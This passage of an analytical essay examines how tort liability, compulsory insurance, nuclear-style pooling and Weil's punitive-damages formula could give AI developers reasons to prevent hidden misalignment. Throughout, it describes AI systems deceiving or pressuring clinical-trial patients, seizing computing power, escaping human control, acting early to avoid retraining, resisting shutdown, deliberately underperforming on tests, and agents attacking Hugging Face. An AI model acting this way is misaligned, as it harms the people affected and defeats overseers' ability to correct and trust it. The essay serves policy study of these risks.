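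Studies of other hazardous industries provide some evidence that limited assets affect companies' behavior. Trout considers two studies of environmental liability strong evidence of this. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied the use of small firms to limit liability for large-scale hazards whose harm takes a long time to appear. Hidden misalignment is similar, because a small company may have closed before anybody discovers the flaw. Boomhower (2019) studied oil and gas producers in Texas, where the state had required companies to post bonds. According to Trout, the study shows that such a requirement can improve environmental outcomes.

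Evidence from small oil producers is a poor guide to how Anthropic or Alphabet would behave. It is more relevant to a start-up with little money, or to a subsidiary that a large company has set up to carry its risks.

### Expected bailouts

A developer may also take less care if it expects the government to rescue it, an effect Trout calls charity hazard. He thinks this requires a disaster large enough to force the government to act and an industry the government considers too important to lose. He thinks the first condition is already met and the second is increasingly likely.

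How a government rescue affects a developer's incentive depends on who is rescued. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government would save the owners of the $5 billion developer from any loss. The basic program would then be worth $25 million to them instead of $50 million. If the government compensated only the victims and let the company fail, the owners would still lose everything, so their incentive would not change. But compensating victims weakens the incentive of a company that could have paid them itself, unless the government recovers the money.

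Trout's brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that government charity was quite limited, although the responsible companies relied on public emergency services. A disaster could also turn the public against AI companies and lead to strict rules instead of a bailout. Ramakrishnan adds that executives could lose much of their wealth, status and power even if a bailout saved their company.

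### Minimum assets

Compulsory liability insurance is the best-known remedy, but a legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such a requirement can make companies more careful and improve their decisions about whether to take part in a risky activity. It can also shut out companies that ought to take part.

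His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage, although its expected harm is only about $100,000. A company willing to pay that $100,000 should be able to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets might exclude it.

The same difficulty would be severe for AI. Under strict liability, Ramakrishnan's developer will buy the comprehensive program only if it has more than $37.5 billion. A rule requiring developers to hold that much would leave the work to a few very rich companies, even though the expected harm after the program is only $200 million. The rule would also have to keep the money available to victims, since a developer may have already promised its cash to suppliers.

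### Parents, lenders and directors

Another approach is to extend liability beyond the developer. Shavell argues that this reduces risk to the extent that the other parties have their own assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A parent company that oversees the training of its subsidiary's models meets both conditions.

Lenders usually have the money to compensate victims, but they can't easily tell whether a model has a hidden flaw. If the law made them liable, they might charge higher interest. The developer would then have less to lose, which could make it less careful. A milder reform would pay victims before lenders when a developer goes bankrupt. Lenders would then have a reason to ask about safety before lending, although a developer could satisfy many of them with the same test reports it shows its customers.

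Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making officers and directors personally liable for certain catastrophes. In one version, they would be liable if the company had not regularly employed competent independent experts to investigate risks of that kind. In another, they would be liable if the company had skipped a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the harm.

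No director could pay $200 billion, but the threat of personal liability could still work. Suppose a director would lose their entire $50 million in the disaster. The last safety step in Ramakrishnan's example cuts the director's expected loss by $200,000. The step costs $150 million, but nearly all of that is other people's money, so the director may support a precaution that the company's shareholders would reject. For the same reason, directors could become too cautious, or capable people could refuse the job.

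Both of Ramakrishnan's versions depend on something a court can check, such as whether the company hired outside experts. They could lead a developer to let outsiders search for hidden flaws, but directors would get no credit for an unrecorded improvement in training. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability could adequately correct the incentives, and concludes that developers also need binding rules in advance.

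Criminal penalties are another way to deter people who have too few assets for damages to be a real threat. Shavell notes that the fear of prison might make them more careful, but that criminal punishment is costly for society. Criminal law is also poorly suited to flaws that executives did not know about, since serious crimes usually require proof of a guilty state of mind.

### When nobody is left to sue

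Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports. If a misaligned system killed everyone, there would be no plaintiffs and no courts, so the developer's expected damages from that outcome are zero under any liability rule, however large its assets.

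Executives would still want to avoid dying, but if they expect a rival to release an equally dangerous model, they may not think holding back their own would make them much safer.

Trout's partial answer is that some causes of human extinction might also cause smaller catastrophes, so precautions against the smaller ones should reduce the risk of extinction. For example, testing a model for a tendency to steal computing power might also reveal that it would use the stolen power to escape human control. A developer facing liability for theft would have a reason to pay for that test, but damages would give it no reason to pay for a precaution that works only against extinction.

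## Insurance and government backing for very large losses

A developer with $5 billion can't pay for $200 billion of harm, but it can buy insurance to cover part of it. Weil and Trout both want the law to require developers of the most advanced AI to carry liability insurance.

### What compulsory insurance changes

If the law required the $5 billion developer in Ramakrishnan's example to carry $20 billion of insurance, victims of the $200 billion disaster would collect $25 billion instead of $5 billion. The insurance would pay out after the developer's own money ran out, which is the order Weil prefers, according to Trout.

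The developer would also have a new reason to reduce the risk. With the basic safety program, the chance of disaster is 1%, so the insurer expects to pay $200 million and has to charge at least that much. With the advanced program, the chance is 0.5% and the insurer could charge $100 million. The premium is due now, so even executives who expect to leave before any disaster have to budget for it.

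Insurance helps victims only with collecting damages, after they have noticed the harm, traced it and won in court. An insurer that expects them to fail will charge very low premiums. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) make this objection to a draft California report, which suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose. In the earlier calculation, the developer expected to pay 39% of the harm. If insurance made collection certain, that share would rise to 43%, just enough to make the $40 million alignment program worth buying.

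### When the insurer can't see the flaw

The next table gives the developer's total expected cost, in millions of dollars, for safety work, premiums and its own losses. An informed insurer knows how much risk remains under each safety program. An uninformed insurer can't tell, so it charges $200 million whatever the developer does.

| Program | No insurance | Informed insurer | Uninformed insurer |
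|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 | 300 |
| Basic | 60 | 260 | 260 |
| Advanced | 75 | 175 | 275 |
| Comprehensive | 205 | 225 | 405 |

The developer chooses the advanced program, which halves the risk, if its insurer is informed, but stays with the basic program if the insurer is uninformed or there is no insurance. When misalignment is hidden, insurers are uninformed, because they see much the same test reports as customers do.

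Insurance can also make a developer less careful, an effect called moral hazard. The $5 billion developer could pay for a $2 billion harm itself, so without insurance it would spend $10 million to cut the risk of that harm by one percentage point, because this reduces its expected liability by $20 million. If a policy covered the whole $2 billion at a fixed premium, the same spending would save it nothing.

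Insurers limit moral hazard with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. With a $1.5 billion deductible, the precaution would save the developer $15 million, so the developer would still pay for it. Weil's arrangement works like a deductible equal to everything the developer owns. It preserves the developer's existing incentive, but adds a new one only if the premium rises and falls with the risk.

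### What an insurer can check

An insurer could raise the premium of a developer whose agents had already misbehaved. If an insurer had known how often OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, it might have demanded better isolation before the attack on Hugging Face. But a flaw that has never caused misbehavior leaves no record. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) also notes that companies have strong reasons to hide AI failures, so the public record is small and unrepresentative. Insurers may avoid collecting detailed failure reports because plaintiffs could obtain them.

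An insurer could also make inspection a condition of cover. Anthropic's auditors found all three planted saboteurs when they had full access to the models, and an insurer could require similar access for independent auditors. It would then have to decide how far to trust a clean result, which is difficult because auditors' success depends heavily on how the flaw arose. Schwarcz and Wolff think most insurers lack the expertise to do this. Trout adds that courts can hold insurers liable for safety services they provide, which discourages them from offering any.

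It is easier to measure how much customers use a model and what it can access. An insurer that knew only that the accounting agent's expected theft averaged 80 cents per job could charge that much per job, and customers would drop the jobs worth less than that to them. This pricing is useful when nobody can find the flaw, but a developer that quietly removed the flaw would keep paying the same rate until its claims record improved.

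Finally, the insurer could exclude harm caused by autonomous agents. The developer's policy would then not cover harm from hidden misalignment, so a law that requires developers to buy insurance has to specify which harms insurers can't exclude.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is an earlier attempt to price a technical risk that insurers could not easily see. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. Victims sued, and companies bought insurance against the cost. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow. It hoped insurers would learn which security measures worked and charge lower premiums to companies that used them.

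Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this largely failed. Insurers relied on questionnaires and rarely examined a customer's systems in depth. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers based prices on revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower the premium. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

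Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that insurance has done little to improve cybersecurity. They expect the same with AI, whose safety is even harder to assess. A flaw in one widely used model could also affect many policyholders at once, so an insurer could not count on most customers' premiums to cover a few claims. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules set in advance will substantially change how developers test their models. California's SB 53 takes that approach and, they point out, does not focus on liability.

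Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that crude prices have kept cyber insurance profitable. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims were only 32.4% of premiums. He argues that even a premium based on size discourages excessive activity, because a company that does more pays more.

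These replies are convincing about visible controls such as multi-factor authentication, which a scan can confirm is on, but no scan can confirm that a model has no hidden goals. An AI insurer could require payment filters, isolated test environments and complete logs, which would limit or expose the damage from a hidden flaw. But it would give no discount for the undocumented training change in the earlier example, even though that change removed 60% of the risk.

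### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Supporters of compulsory insurance for AI often point to nuclear power. In the 1950s, utilities were reluctant to build reactors because they could not insure against a major accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has extended until the end of 2065.

The Price-Anderson Act makes a reactor's owner responsible for all the nuclear damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defenses, so victims have much less to prove. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe how the compensation is funded.

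| Layer | Who pays | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | A pool of private insurers, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

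Retrospective premiums are payments that reactor owners make only after an accident, even if it happened at another owner's reactor. Together, the layers of coverage provide about $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

The first layer is cheap. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of its $500 million in cover. ANI describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for each site. No accident has exhausted this layer. The largest claims, about $71 million in total, came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

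The cap would matter in a worse accident. The Congressional Research Service reports that Japan's Fukushima disaster has cost the public more than $90 billion. The US limit for a similar accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion. Critics consider the cap a subsidy, because the industry does not pay for insurance against the worst outcomes. Supporters answer that victims get reliable compensation, perhaps faster than through ordinary lawsuits.

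Pooling also weakens the direct incentive to prevent an accident. An owner whose reactor melts down pays the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other owner, which is about 1% of the second layer for an owner with one reactor. The prospect of losing the reactor is still a strong incentive, but other companies would pay for most of the damage to other people.

Inspection makes up for some of this. ANI's nuclear engineers visit each site, and ANI adds a surcharge for poorer safety. Trout reports that ANI's ratings correlate with those of the NRC and of the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute once helped force out a utility's chief executive by telling the company's board and the regulator about unheeded safety warnings. Every owner has a reason to support such pressure, because it might have to pay for another owner's accident.

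Nuclear insurers have also estimated risk fairly well with little data. A 1981 study of their premiums found that they were assuming one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The government's latest estimate at the time was one per 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual events supported the insurers. But the engineers behind those estimates understood reactor failures much better than anyone understands a large model's hidden dispositions.

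### A proposal to copy it for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The legal definition might refer to the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or the target (such as a power grid). The accounting agent's $80,000 theft would stay under ordinary tort law.

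The developer would be strictly liable for these events. Its liability would also be exclusive, meaning victims could not sue the deployer or the user. Insurers would then not have to cover several companies for the same disaster. Exclusive liability usually weakens other companies' incentives to prevent harm, but this effect is small when the flaw is hidden, because a deployer that couldn't have known about the flaw could have done little to prevent the harm.

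Liability would also be capped, which is the most disputed part. A cap limits what a rich company can lose, just as a shortage of money limits what a poor one can lose. If the law copied the nuclear cap of $16.3 billion, a developer with $131.7 billion, like Anthropic in June, would risk only about an eighth of what it risks now. The last safety step in Ramakrishnan's example costs $150 million. With the cap, it would reduce this developer's expected liability by $65 million instead of $527 million, so the developer would no longer take it.

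Trout answers that a developer's assets already limit its liability in practice. He would set the cap well above what the developer could pay and require it to buy insurance. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would lead to more care, and thinks it would only reduce how much developers do. But his later paper estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, so under a $200 billion cap most of the liability would still depend on the developer's own assets. His answer works better for a start-up with $5 billion than for the largest companies.

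A pool of AI developers would also have far fewer members than the nuclear one. Collecting $15 billion from 95 reactors takes $158 million each, but collecting it from five developers would take $3 billion each. Each developer would have a strong reason to watch the others, but might be reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine its unreleased models.

### When insurers make companies safer

Trout (2025) finds that insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard when companies are already taking too little care and insurers work hard enough to correct this. Studies of pollution insurance fit his view. Cover for small, frequent pollution seems to have done little good or made matters worse, while cover for catastrophic pollution, such as leaking storage tanks, seems to have made companies more careful.

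Insurers make the most effort to prevent losses when they have a few large customers, high policy limits and a specialized business. Most of the insurers with the best records are mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. Clear and strict liability also helps, because an insurer that can win cases by disputing fault may find it cheaper to pay lawyers than to improve safety. Under negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry may even prefer not to fund better safety methods, since they could raise the standard of care its customers must meet.

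In an abstract posted by LexBlog, Geistfeld objects to relying on strict liability because many injured people already have health insurance, so a developer's policy would often cover the same bills. People would pay for this duplicate coverage through higher prices, and that cost could outweigh the gain in safety. The duplication would be smaller in a catastrophe, since Trout finds that existing policies leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophes.

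Trout based the $20 billion figure in his test of developers' finances, described earlier, on the limits of the insurance market. The largest property and casualty policies provide coverage in the low billions, and a few companies combine several policies to reach the low tens of billions. He thinks the biggest developers could pay that much, so he expects insurance to help mainly by correcting other problems, such as overconfidence and the underfunding of safety research.

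He recommends requiring only the most advanced developers to insure, for perhaps $2 billion or more, against named catastrophes that insurers could not exclude. He would bar developers from using captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parent company) because a captive isn't independent and wouldn't challenge the parent's judgment.

Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, about 30 to 45 times the nuclear rate. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million, so the government would have to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer or, failing that, force insurers into a joint pool.

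Premiums alone would give developers only a weak incentive to invest in alignment. At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. A developer that halved its risk of disaster from 1% to 0.5% would deserve a discount of only $10 million, far less than the advanced program's $40 million cost. Trout therefore relies mainly on requirements that a specialized insurer could impose, such as safety audits and minimum safeguards. How much these would help with hidden misalignment depends on whether the audits can find it.

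### What insurers offered by early 2026

Most AI companies have had to rely on ordinary policies. According to Trout, errors and omissions insurance might pay if a carelessly built agent made a wrongful financial transaction, and general liability insurance might pay if AI in a physical product injured somebody. Few policies mentioned AI explicitly. Brokers expected ordinary policies to cover most of the small losses seen so far, but insurers were starting to exclude AI. Trout cites a November 2025 trade report that Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, would introduce general liability exclusions for generative AI.

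These policies already left most catastrophes uncovered. Trout says they almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and acts resembling war, and limits on each claim keep payments well below a policy's total limit.

Several start-ups were competing to help insurers offer dedicated AI cover, including Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These products mainly help businesses trust the AI tools they buy. A few insurers had for years offered narrow guarantees of an AI system's performance, but Schwarcz and Wolff note that these do not cover the larger safety risks. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already faced.

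### Cover that rises with dangerous capabilities

Weil proposes that the amount of insurance a developer must carry should rise with its model's dangerous capabilities. The developer of a model that could attack a power grid, for example, would need far more insurance than the developer of one that could only write advertisements.

This suits hidden misalignment because capabilities are easier to test than dispositions. Testers can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds, without knowing whether it would do so unasked. The developer would then pay more for a model that could do great damage if it turned out to be misaligned. But a model may deliberately underperform on tests, as some did in the auditing game described earlier, and a misaligned model might be the most likely to do so.

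The required cover could also exceed what insurers sell. If the law then barred the model's release, insurers would in effect decide which models reached the public. That might be sensible caution if insurers judged the risk well, but they might refuse cover simply because they had no data. Trout thinks stopping AI development because insurance was unavailable would be a pyrrhic victory.

### The government as last insurer

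The government often backs risks that private insurers abandon. Before September 11, 2001, ordinary commercial policies usually included terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and insurers quickly raised prices or stopped offering terrorism cover. The premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Lenders often required terrorism insurance, so major construction projects stalled until the government provided cheaper cover. Trout warns that an AI disaster could cause a similar freeze.

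Government backing can be combined with penalties. Under Price-Anderson, the Department of Energy can cover the entire liability of the contractors that run its nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per accident. It can also fine them for breaking safety rules, and their staff and directors can face criminal charges for knowing and willful violations. An AI law could do the same, but its safety rules would have to specify what a developer should do about flaws nobody can detect.

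Trout also suggests that the government could charge developers premiums for disasters that no private insurer would cover and spend the money on safety. The premiums would work like a tax on risk, paid before any harm occurred. For them to reward alignment, officials would have to know which models were riskier, and they would face the same difficulty as insurers in finding out. Trout mentions prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as a possible way to set the premiums, but says they need much more work.

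A flat charge would be simpler. The US fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, which careful and careless companies pay at the same rate. Trout considers this kind of fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would exhaust any plausible insurance policy. A flat charge could raise money in advance for such a loss, but a developer that made its model safer would still pay the same.

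## Punitive damages for harms that could never be compensated

Weil proposes a charge that rises with the risk a developer took, rather than a flat one. If an AI system caused harm that a court can compensate, in a way that showed its developer was also risking a disaster it could never pay for, the jury would add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster, even though it didn't happen.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the claim that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Its two main proposals are punitive damages and strict liability. According to Ramakrishnan, the Oregon Law Review will publish the paper in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

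Weil's main example is an AI agent that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. Too few people volunteer, so the agent deceives or pressures patients into joining and doesn't tell its supervisors. Some of the patients fall ill and sue. The developer can pay for their injuries, but Weil wants it to pay for the wider risk too, because when it released the agent it could not have been sure that a failure would be limited to a clinical trial.

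His scheme needs a line between harms that ordinary damages can compensate and harms they can't. His 2024 draft put the line at $1 trillion, but in the AXRP interview he said that insurance policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. He would start with a low figure and let developers raise it by showing that they can buy more insurance. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of harms above $100 billion.

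### Multiplying damages when some injurers escape

*Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues for using punitive damages to correct the incentives of companies that sometimes escape liability. It proposes that total damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. If a company pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, it should pay four times the harm when a court does hold it liable.

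In the earlier example, victims had about a 43% chance of noticing a harm, tracing it and winning in court. Under this rule, a developer whose agent stole $80,000 would owe about $185,000, including about $105,000 in punitive damages. Across all such thefts, the developer's average payment would equal the average harm.

Judges occasionally reason this way. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), two guests sued a Chicago motel over bedbugs that its managers knew about and had refused to deal with. The jury gave each guest $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Judge Posner upheld the awards, partly because a motel that hides its bedbugs will often escape paying.

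The multiplier doesn't help with a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, because increasing an award that already exceeds the developer's assets recovers no more money. Weil proposes charging for the risk of such a disaster earlier, while the developer can still pay.

### Weil's formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk* gives a formula for S, the punitive damages that one plaintiff would receive:

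S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

Suppose a model has a hidden tendency to seize computing power. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that this leads to a $5 trillion catastrophe, so the expected loss is $500 million. There is also a 1% chance that the tendency first causes a smaller accident, which does $10 million of damage to one company's data center.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
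| N | Expected harm too large to compensate | $500 million |
| CP | The plaintiff's own compensatory damages | $10 million |
| CT | Total expected harm that courts could compensate | 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 |
| EP | How much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk | 1 |
| EA | The average of that figure over all the compensable harms | 1 |
| S | Punitive damages for this plaintiff | $50 billion |

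The developer has a 1% chance of paying $50 billion, so its expected liability is $500 million, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe. It then has as much reason to prevent the catastrophe as society does.

But $50 billion is more than the roughly $20 billion that Trout thinks insurers could feasibly cover. A developer that could not pay for the catastrophe may also be unable to pay damages for an incident that warned of it. If the data center's owner had only a 43% chance of winning damages, Polinsky and Shavell's correction would raise the award to about $116 billion.

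Weil suggests that CT would not be hard to estimate, because a developer would withdraw a model that had revealed its misalignment, and the court could add up the compensable harm the model had done. In the example, this method would make CT $10 million and the award $500 million. A developer with a 1% chance of paying that award would expect to pay only $5 million. Unless the smaller harm was almost certain to happen, the court also has to estimate how likely it was.

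### The link between the small harm and the large one

EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the uninsurable risk. If precautions that would halve the plaintiff's expected harm would also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

Suppose the clinical-trial agent deceives some patients and miscalculates the doses of others, and each problem accounts for half of the compensable harm. EP is 0.9 for deception and 0.1 for dosing, so the average, EA, is 0.5. If N is $500 million, the deceived patients share $450 million and those who got the wrong dose share $50 million. The developer therefore has far more reason to fix the deception than the dosing errors.

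Because the formula divides by EA, it only splits N between cases. If dosing errors were the only compensable harm, EP would equal EA, and their victims would receive the whole $500 million even though preventing the errors would barely reduce the larger risk. In reply to a critic, Weil describes a stricter rule that allows punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of further reducing the small harm would also reduce the large one. A court could apply this rule by multiplying by EP without dividing by EA, but the developer would then expect to pay less than N.

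### Whether smaller harms come first

The scheme gives a developer no incentive if its model would never cause a compensable harm before the catastrophe. Weil says the scheme needs only a high chance that each dangerous system will cause at least one such harm. Even if developers prevent all of these harms, the scheme will have worked, because the expectation of paying damages changes their behavior.

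Weil gives reasons to expect these warnings. A misaligned system may care only about its current task and not mind getting caught afterwards. Another may scam people online to gather resources and take over the server it runs on before somebody shuts it down. He adds, citing the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that a system that expects retraining to change its goals may act early, even though it may well fail.

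The 2026 attacks by OpenAI's agents and Mythos 5 partly support his argument. But Hugging Face has not sued, and its losses were mostly financial, so a jury would have had no compensatory damages to put into the formula. The chance of winning billions would make victims more willing to sue, but it would not help a victim whose losses are not legally recoverable, since punitive damages normally require a successful claim.

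These incidents are also weak evidence about a model that hides its aims until it can achieve them. The better a model hides, the less likely it is to cause a small harm first, and the larger the award has to be when it does. Since the award is N divided by the chance of a small harm, the developer can pay it only if that chance is at least N divided by its assets. If N is $500 million, a developer with $131.7 billion in assets, like Anthropic in June, can pay if the chance is at least 0.38%. For a developer with $5 billion, the chance must be at least 10%.

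Weil hopes that even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different one would, so developers could not count on avoiding liability. This is plausible if developers can't predict which models will hide their aims. He accepts that the scheme would not work very well if developers' decision-makers expect warnings to be rare. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, he makes the same point, and also thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make a developer pay for the harm that follows when its progress pushes rivals to rush.

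### Suppressing the small harm and leaving the large one

A developer could also spend its money on avoiding the small harms. In the invented example, suppose a patch would cut the chance of the smaller accident, damage to data centers, by 60% without changing the model's tendency to seize computing power. A change in training would weaken that tendency and cut the chances of both the smaller and the larger accident by 60%.

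The next table gives the developer's expected punitive damages, assuming it has $131.7 billion. An informed jury knows how likely each harm was after the developer's work. An uninformed jury uses the original figures, so it awards $50 billion whatever the developer did.

| What the developer does | Expected loss from the catastrophe | Expected punitive damages, informed jury | Expected punitive damages, uninformed jury |
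|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Patch | $500 million | $500 million | $200 million |
| Change in training | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |

With an informed jury, the developer gains nothing from the patch, because the award rises to $125 billion to offset the lower chance of the smaller accident. Weil relies on this feature of the formula. With an uninformed jury, the patch saves the developer as much as the change in training, so the developer will choose whichever is cheaper. Juries are likely to be uninformed when misalignment is hidden, since outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has removed a tendency or only its visible symptoms.

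Even an informed jury can't correct for a patch that makes the smaller accident too rare. If the patch cut the chance of that accident to 0.1%, the award would have to be $500 billion. The developer could pay only $131.7 billion, so its expected payment would fall to about $132 million, even though the catastrophe would be just as likely.

A poorer developer gains even less from a real fix. Suppose a developer with $5 billion halves the chance of the catastrophe without changing the chance of the smaller accident. The punitive award falls from $50 billion to $25 billion, but the developer would lose its $5 billion either way. It can reduce its expected punitive damages only by making the smaller accident rarer.

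Weil acknowledges the danger that companies will eliminate the small harms that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore have courts give heavy weight to EP. This helps when the only practical way to prevent the small harm is to change the model's disposition, as may be true of the agent that deceives patients. It helps less with the accounting agent that steals. A payment filter would cheaply stop most of its thefts but do little about the tendency behind them, so EP would be low. A court would then award little in punitive damages, although the theft is alarming evidence about the model.

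### Estimating a probability of one in a million

Jurors would have to estimate N. Weil wants them to use the estimate a reasonable person would have made at the time of training or release, with the information the developer had or should have had. They should not raise it because the model later did harm, or lower it because the harm turned out to be small.

He suggests that experts list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and test each one to estimate the chance that the model is able to do it and the chance that it would if it could. In the example, a 20% chance that the model could seize enough computing power and a 1 in 2,000 chance that it would try give a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from the whole list gives a minimum for N, because the experts will have missed some ways. The experts could also consider signs such as resistance to being shut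 down.

The chance that the model would try is much harder to measure. A developer whose model passed every reasonable test could argue that a tiny estimate was also reasonable. Weil thinks a developer could not have been more than 99.9999% sure that the clinical-trial agent would not fail more catastrophically. If so, N would depend on a general doubt about advanced models and be much the same for careful and careless developers. Extra alignment work that nobody could see would then benefit a developer only by reducing the small harms it caused.

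Small differences in tiny probabilities also change N enormously. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of all 8 billion people alive would cost $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore comes to $80 billion. In the interview, Weil paired this risk with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, which adds only $1 billion. If an expert persuades the jury that the chance of extinction was one in ten million instead, the developer saves $72 billion, and no record of past extinctions could show who was right. Courts also tend to value deaths somewhat lower than regulators do, largely because they ignore what a life was worth to the person who lost it, a rule Weil would also change.

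He replies that juries already put numbers on pain and suffering, and that rough estimates are good enough if they're unbiased. But overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out when the developer can't pay the highest awards. Suppose nine juries in ten would award nothing and the tenth would award $500 billion. The average award would be the correct $50 billion, but a developer with $131.7 billion would pay only about $13 billion on average.

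Weil's better reply is that regulators would need to know even more than juries.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more mechanical rule to limit the discretion of judges and juries. A court would go through a checklist of worrying features, such as whether the system was improving itself, and multiply the base amount by a fixed number once for each feature that applied. If the fixed number were three, damages would be nine times the base amount for a system with two of the features and 243 times for one with five. Weil objects that many of the features are matters of degree, and that the result is only loosely related to the risk. He would accept a fixed formula if someone devised one that was accurate enough and easier to apply than his own.

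### Malice or recklessness

To get punitive damages, a plaintiff usually has to prove malice or recklessness by stronger evidence than a civil case normally requires. Weil compares recklessness to gross negligence, a choice so bad that even an ordinarily careless person would not have made it. The developer of the clinical-trial agent thought the agent was safe and might not have been careless at all. Weil's scheme therefore works only if courts or legislators drop the requirement of malice or recklessness.

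A plaintiff could sometimes meet the standard for punitive damages under current law. Ramakrishnan notes that these damages may well be justified if a developer knew of a very significant risk that its model would malfunction and released it anyway. California makes a similar allegation against OpenAI, that it knowingly tested models without adequate safeguards. But plaintiffs are least likely to be able to prove what the developer knew when the flaw was hidden from the developer too. Basing punitive damages on such knowledge can also make developers reluctant to acquire it.

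Weil thinks the best reason for punitive damages is that compensation alone would deter too little, which can be true even without malice. Polinsky and Shavell argued along the same lines more than 25 years ago, but courts still require a guilty state of mind. Weil suspects that many people see punitive damages as an expression of society's disapproval, which seems inappropriate for a company that wasn't careless. He tells litigants to make the argument anyway, but does not expect them to succeed.

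State courts sometimes reconsider their standard. TortsProf Blog reports that in *Guieb v. Guieb* (2025), Hawaii's highest court adopted the standard in a draft of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Remedies. Weil's rule, however, has no support comparable to the American Law Institute's backing of a Restatement.

### The constitutional limits

The US Constitution forbids states to take property without due process of law, and since the 1990s the Supreme Court has used that rule to strike down very large punitive awards.

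In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), BMW had sold a repainted car as new, and the buyer lost about $4,000 as a result. The Alabama courts approved $2 million in punitive damages, which the Supreme Court found grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct.

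*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the comparison with harm stricter. The Utah courts had awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that treated a customer and his wife in bad faith. The Supreme Court rejected the award and said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Nine times the $10 million in the invented example is $90 million. With a 1% chance of paying that, the developer would expect to pay $900,000, less than 0.2% of the expected loss from the catastrophe.

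The Utah court had defended its award partly with reasoning like Polinsky and Shavell's, accepting that State Farm would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The Supreme Court held that this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Later that year, Posner upheld punitive awards of about 37 times the compensation in the bedbug case, but the compensation was only $5,000 per guest.

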